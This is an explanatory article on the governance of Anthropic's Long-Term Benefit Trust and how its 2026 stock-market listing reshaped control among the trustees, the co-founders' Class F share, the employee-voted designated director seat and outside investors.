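| Vas Narasimhan | Medicine | 14 April 2026 | – |

### What the trustees do between elections

The trustees evidently do more than elect a director once or twice a year. The Financial Times has reported that they meet every week and hold regular sessions with Anthropic's management, and that they advised the company on the limited release of Mythos, one of its most capable models. If they did give that advice, they were involved in the kind of decision Anthropic had in mind when it created the Trust. It is harder to tell how much their advice mattered, because Anthropic may have wanted a cautious release anyway.

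Anthropic consults the trustees on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching safeguards to the dangers of more capable models. The board, not the Trust, approves any change to the policy, according to the Anthropic employee who defended the Trust in 2025.

None of these powers lets the Trust veto a release. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article by Theo Francis, described the Trust as opaque and able to block important decisions under rules that Anthropic had not disclosed. But the certificate that loops read earlier in October gave the Trust only rights to advance notice, apart from a say over converting its own stock. The notice rights also covered the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and loops presumed that the trustees would respond to a notice through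 their directors. With one seat empty, those directors could not have stopped such a transfer without another director's vote.

### Whether trustees can be independent if Anthropic may hire them

Trustees cannot hold equity in Anthropic while they serve, but Cuéllar's move drew attention to the jobs they might take there afterwards. A trustee who hopes for a senior job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its leaders, and Anthropic has not announced any waiting period before a former trustee can take such a job.

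Cuéllar was also one of only three trustees when the Trust elected Narasimhan and, probably, Liddell. Less than four months after Narasimhan's election, Cuéllar took a job under Daniela Amodei, who sat on the same board. The trustees are supposed to choose directors who will hold managers like her to account.

There are reasonable replies. Cuéllar gave up his seat when he took the job, so he did not oversee the company while working for it. In January he had announced plans to go to Stanford, and he went there in July, which suggests he did not join the Trust as a route into Anthropic. No evidence has emerged that he was lenient with the company. Morley and colleagues also wrote in 2023 that they had designed the Trust to work closely with Anthropic as well as to be independent, and people who work closely together sometimes hire each other.

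These replies defend Cuéllar better than they defend the rules. Nobody outside knows when he and Anthropic first discussed the job, or whether he took part in the Trust's business during those discussions. The next trustee could be in the same position and behave worse. Governments often make officials wait before joining companies they have overseen. A similar rule for trustees would remove much of the temptation, though it might put off some good candidates.

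Other trustees have milder ties to the company. Bernanke was to assist with Anthropic's own research. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reported that Stubbs had helped Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences obtain access to Claude and other AI models while he was its AI adviser, a role he left less than three weeks before joining the Trust. He was acting for the customer, and neither tie gives a trustee a stake in Anthropic's profits, but both suggest that the trustees are drawn from people who already think fairly well of the company and its products.

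### A Trust without an AI safety specialist

In the prospectus, Anthropic still named AI safety first among the fields of expertise it intended the trustees to have. But when it introduced Bernanke in July, it listed the trustees' experience as global health, national security, law, policy and economics. Stubbs then brought experience in physics. Nobody with a career in AI safety had joined the Trust since Christiano left in April 2024.

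Kingston, writing before Stubbs's appointment, thought the trustees were well equipped to consider foreign policy and economic disruption. They seemed to Kingston weaker on alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend) and on the risk of people losing control of such a system. Stein-Perlman had made a similar complaint about the trustees and the directors they chose. The makeup of the board's safety and risk committee gives some support to the complaint about the directors, since Narasimhan's background is in medicine and Liddell's is in finance and government.

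One answer is that trustees need good judgement more than technical skill, because their main job is to choose directors. They can also ask Anthropic for information and resources. Narasimhan has spent years in an industry where products need a regulator's approval before they can be sold, and Stubbs is used to judging evidence from large scientific projects. A trustee also doesn't have to be a specialist to take the worst risks seriously. Kingston pointed out that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone.

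Advising the company also requires noticing when a report on a new model's safeguards relies on a test that was too easy or leaves out an important one. Trustees who cannot do that must rely on experts, and the most convenient experts work for Anthropic, the company the trustees are meant to check. Stubbs may reduce the problem, but he has not specialised in how AI systems deceive their testers or escape control.

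The trustees could use the empty fifth seat to appoint a specialist. It may be hard to find one without a conflict of interest, because many people who know the field well work for AI companies, organisations that try to influence AI policy, or governments that test the models. The Trust lost Matheny to policy work and Christiano to government testing.

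## What the stock market listing changed in autumn 2026

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October, five days after Stubbs joined the Trust. The company confirmed that the Trust would elect a majority of the board. But it gave seven co-founders control of nearly all other stockholder decisions, and gave employees a new class of stock whose votes could overrule the trustees in one situation.

Investors bought the shares anyway. On 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still proposed offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, with the same terms for the Trust, the co-founders and employees. A day later Anthropic (2026) raised the offering to 980 million shares at $83. Trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November. The banks running the sale then took up their option on another 147 million shares, and Anthropic (2026) closed the offering on 20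 November with about $93.5 billion of stock sold.

### The co-founders' share

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock, of which only Class A and Class N carry economic rights. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the five classes.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, co-founders and other investors | One per share, at most 49.9% of general stockholder votes |
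| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, the co-founders' company | 50.1% of general stockholder votes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them |
| T (one share) | The Trust | Election and removal of the Class T directors |

Founder LLC's members are Dario and Daniela Amodei and five other co-founders. Ben Mann is not a member, although Anthropic still considers it fair to call him a co-founder, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026). Issuing new stock cannot dilute Founder LLC's 50.1% of the votes, and each member can give away up to 98% of their stock and still have a say in how it uses them. Each has pledged to give away 80%. In a prospectus passage quoted by Lichtenberg, Anthropic warned buyers of Class A stock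 that their votes would rarely change the outcome of a stockholder vote or board election.

Outside investors also lost the board seat reserved for them. Before the listing, holders of voting preferred stock elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. Now the co-founders' 50.1% is enough to decide all three seats that the Trust does not fill.

When a majority of the co-founders back one side, Founder LLC casts its Class F votes that way. When they can't form a majority, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If 70% of Class A votes favoured a candidate, 70% of the Class F votes would too, so ordinary stockholders would decide the result. Dario Amodei would have some extra influence even then, because two charities have given him irrevocable authority to vote their shares (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

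The Class F share lapses once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven co-founders as members for 90 days. If each member has one vote, the Amodeis currently need two of the other five to form a majority. But if four members left, any two of the remaining three could control 50.1% of Anthropic's votes. The co-founders may also choose to end their control ten years after the listing, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article published on 27 October.

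### The designated director

The Trust elects four of the seven directors but has sole control over only three of those seats. The fourth belongs to a "designated" director, according to 凤凰网's summary of TechCrunch's account. When the Trust picks someone for this seat, or removes the person in it without cause (without alleging misconduct), the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

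Other sources support parts of this account. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) cites the company's proposed certificate of incorporation as placing "additional approval requirements" on one of the Trust's seats. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described planned employee stock that would break ties on some corporate issues. Anthropic wrote on the prospectus cover that the Trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, and the designated seat would explain why it used that word. The claims about the committee's power to refuse and the rule on removal without cause rest on TechCrunch's report.

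This check appears to be new. When loops described the certificate in early October, the Trust had four seats with no such condition on any of them, though the private Voting Agreement might have contained one. If the check came with the listing, then others gained the ability to contest one of the Trust's four seats, leaving three that are the Trust's alone.

The voters would presumably be the holders of Class E stock. Rijo reported that the co-founders can't own it and that employees lose theirs if they join a competitor. So the Amodeis would have no vote in a dispute over the designated director, but they manage the people who would. Daniela Amodei also sits on the committee that can start the dispute. KSL named no other member. If the rest are directors the Trust elected, they could outvote her and let the Trust's choice stand.

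### Could the trustees replace the chief executive?

If the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei and wanted to replace him, they couldn't dismiss him themselves. They would need four directors to vote for it, assuming the board has all seven members, every director votes and a simple majority decides.

| Seats | Who chooses the director | Votes the trustees could secure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The Trust alone | 3 |
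| 1 (designated) | The Trust, unless the committee refuses and employees side against it | 0 or 1 |
| 3 | Stockholders, with the co-founders holding 50.1% of the votes | 0 |
| 7 | | 3 or 4 |

The three directors in the first row don't have to obey the trustees, but the trustees could replace any who refused to act. The outcome then depends on who holds the designated seat when the dispute begins.

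If that director already agrees with the trustees, the board can dismiss Amodei by four votes to three. Employees would have no say, because the committee can object only to the designated director's appointment or removal, not to how the director votes. If the designated director supports Amodei, the trustees would first have to remove the director. The nominating committee, which includes the chief executive's sister, could object, and the employees would then decide. If they side against the trustees, the director stays and Amodei keeps his job.

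One of the Trust's four seats was empty at the time of the listing, and it may be the designated one. If it is, the trustees would have to get a new director past the same committee. If they failed, the vote would be three to three, which is not enough to dismiss anyone. However, if a conflict-of-interest rule kept Amodei from voting on his own dismissal as chief executive, the three Trust directors would outnumber the other two and could remove him.

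The trustees could avoid much of this by filling the designated seat during a quiet period with someone willing to stand up to management. The committee would have less reason to object then, and it could not undo the appointment later without the trustees' help.

OpenAI's crisis in 2023 suggests how employees might behave. OpenAI's employees had no vote, but they revolted when the board dismissed Sam Altman. Investors added pressure, and most of the directors responsible soon left. According to 凤凰网, TechCrunch noted that Anthropic's structure seems to make this kind of employee power official.

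The comparison is imperfect because, as Stokel-Walker pointed out, an independent review found that Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. Anthropic's employees might be more sympathetic to trustees who could show them that the chief executive was about to release something dangerous, but they would also be thinking about their jobs, their loyalty to the founders and the value of their stock. A formal vote gives the trustees a chance that OpenAI's board lacked to make their case to employees before the dismissal. Winning that vote would make a later revolt much less likely.

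### Whether the Trust can block a decision

Anthropic stated in the prospectus that the Trust's share carries no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, apart from electing and removing the Trust's directors. The Trust also has rights to advance notice, which let the trustees object but don't let them block a decision. The Wall Street Journal's description of a Trust that can block decisions, which Bilanz published in German, is therefore misleading if it means a general veto.

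The Trust can stop most decisions only through the directors it elects, who are supposed to use their own judgement, and a decision may never reach them. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen anything in the prospectus that explicitly required management to defer to the board on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model.

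The one real exception involves Risk Reports, Anthropic's assessments of its models' dangers. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a report is good enough to go ahead. But both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report, Sharma wrote, if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to risks that other developers' AI makes unavoidable.

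This could matter a good deal, because "our rivals will do it anyway" is the argument one would expect from an AI company in a close race, and the trustees could refuse to accept it. But their power comes from a company policy, which the board can change, rather than from the certificate of incorporation. Someone must also decide that a particular report relies "heavily" on the argument. Sharma asked who makes sure that the company obtains the required approvals before it proceeds, and how it would resolve a disagreement between management, the board and the Trust.

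### The Trust Agreement becomes public

Anthropic published the Trust Agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to the prospectus, according to Rijo's list. Stein-Perlman had been asking for the Trust Agreement since 2024. Outsiders could now see who can sue the trustees, a question the company's lawyers had answered in 2023 without giving figures.

Sharma reported that an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a full year before suing, and keep it until the case ends. The calculation excludes the Class F share and any shares the trustees own. At Anthropic's listing price, a 10% holding would cost tens of billions of dollars. By comparison, someone with $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation can sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit.

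The company, the trustees and the holder of the Class F share can enforce the agreement without meeting the 10% test. The co-founders therefore have their own right to sue the trustees, through Founder LLC. They would be well placed to act if the trustees ignored their duties, but they could also threaten an expensive lawsuit against trustees trying to restrain them. Members of the public still have no way to intervene on the trustees' side.

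The Trust has no expiry date. According to 凤凰网's summary, once the co-founders' control has ended, the Trust will continue until 85% of ordinary stockholders vote to end it, or until it decides to withdraw and the board agrees. The old supermajority override also required 85%, but the listing makes that harder to reach because many small investors in public companies never vote.

The summary does not make clear whether stockholders could hold such a vote while the Class F share exists. If they could, and if the co-founders' 50.1% counted towards the total, reaching the 85% needed to end the Trust would take the co-founders' support and about 70% of the Class A votes. If only Class A votes counted, the co-founders would have much less influence.

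The paper on OpenAI and Anthropic that Fortune discussed in June cites the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's as a warning. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect Ben & Jerry's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever faced a backlash and sold the Israeli business to a local licensee who kept selling there, and the independent board sued. The paper argues that independent guardians of a company's mission can both hurt investors and damage their own cause, which would explain why Anthropic's investors wanted a way to remove them.

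The Trust is in a stronger position than the Ben & Jerry's board was. Ben & Jerry's was a subsidiary, so Unilever could sell part of the business over the board's objections. Anthropic has no parent company, and the Trust elects most of the directors who would have to approve a comparable sale. A similar standoff is therefore less likely, but bad trustees could do more harm, so the argument for some kind of exit is stronger at Anthropic.

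### Who gains from the new structure

Anthropic justifies the Class F share by describing its co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", a phrase from the prospectus that KSL quoted. The share does protect the company from outside investors. An investor who bought every Class A share on the market would still have only 49.9% of the general vote and could not replace any director while the co-founders stayed united.

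After the co-founders' share lapses, the board will split into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace all the stockholders' directors at once. The buyer could never elect a majority while the Trust kept its seats. Even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the Class T stock, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, but this protection is weak because hardly anyone can enforce them.

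The stewardship argument is less convincing as a reason to let the co-founders check the Trust. The Amodeis run the company, so its directors are supposed to oversee them. They now share control of the other three board seats, and one of them sits on the committee that can challenge the Trust's fourth choice. An employee vote makes this fairer than a simple veto for the co-founders would be, but the employees would not be disinterested.

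Mowshowitz concluded that the co-founders will largely run Anthropic as long as they hold the Class F share, and that the Trust will run it only after enough of them have left. The terms support this, except that the co-founders don't control the Trust's three uncontested seats. If the trustees filled those seats with determined people, they would need just one more vote on the board.

Frazier called the arrangement "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen", but also "a gamble of sorts" on the character of five people. He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees might help preserve the mission or make the trustees less independent. In the podcast episode *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), he and the law professor Roberto Tallarita discussed the prospectus as an experiment in governance under the pressures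 of a public company.

Large investors have objected for years to companies that sell stock to the public while insiders keep most of the votes, but such listings are still common. In 2025, 41% of companies going public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cited. Technology companies with several classes have also beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This record helps explain why so many investors bought Anthropic's shares on these terms, though it doesn't show that founder control improves performance, because founders of the most promising companies can demand more from investors.

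Investors without votes can also put pressure on a company. Rijo reported that Google's stock has no votes, but that its contract allows it to tie $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue targets. A board that delayed a profitable model might therefore lose funding from a backer as well as revenue from customers. Sharma suggested that boards prepare for this by working out the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch, including continuing computing bills and the effect on executives' pay.

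Anthropic could probably afford a pause. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it had $131 billion on hand before the listing and had generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026. But it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, so a long pause would be much harder to pay for than a short one.
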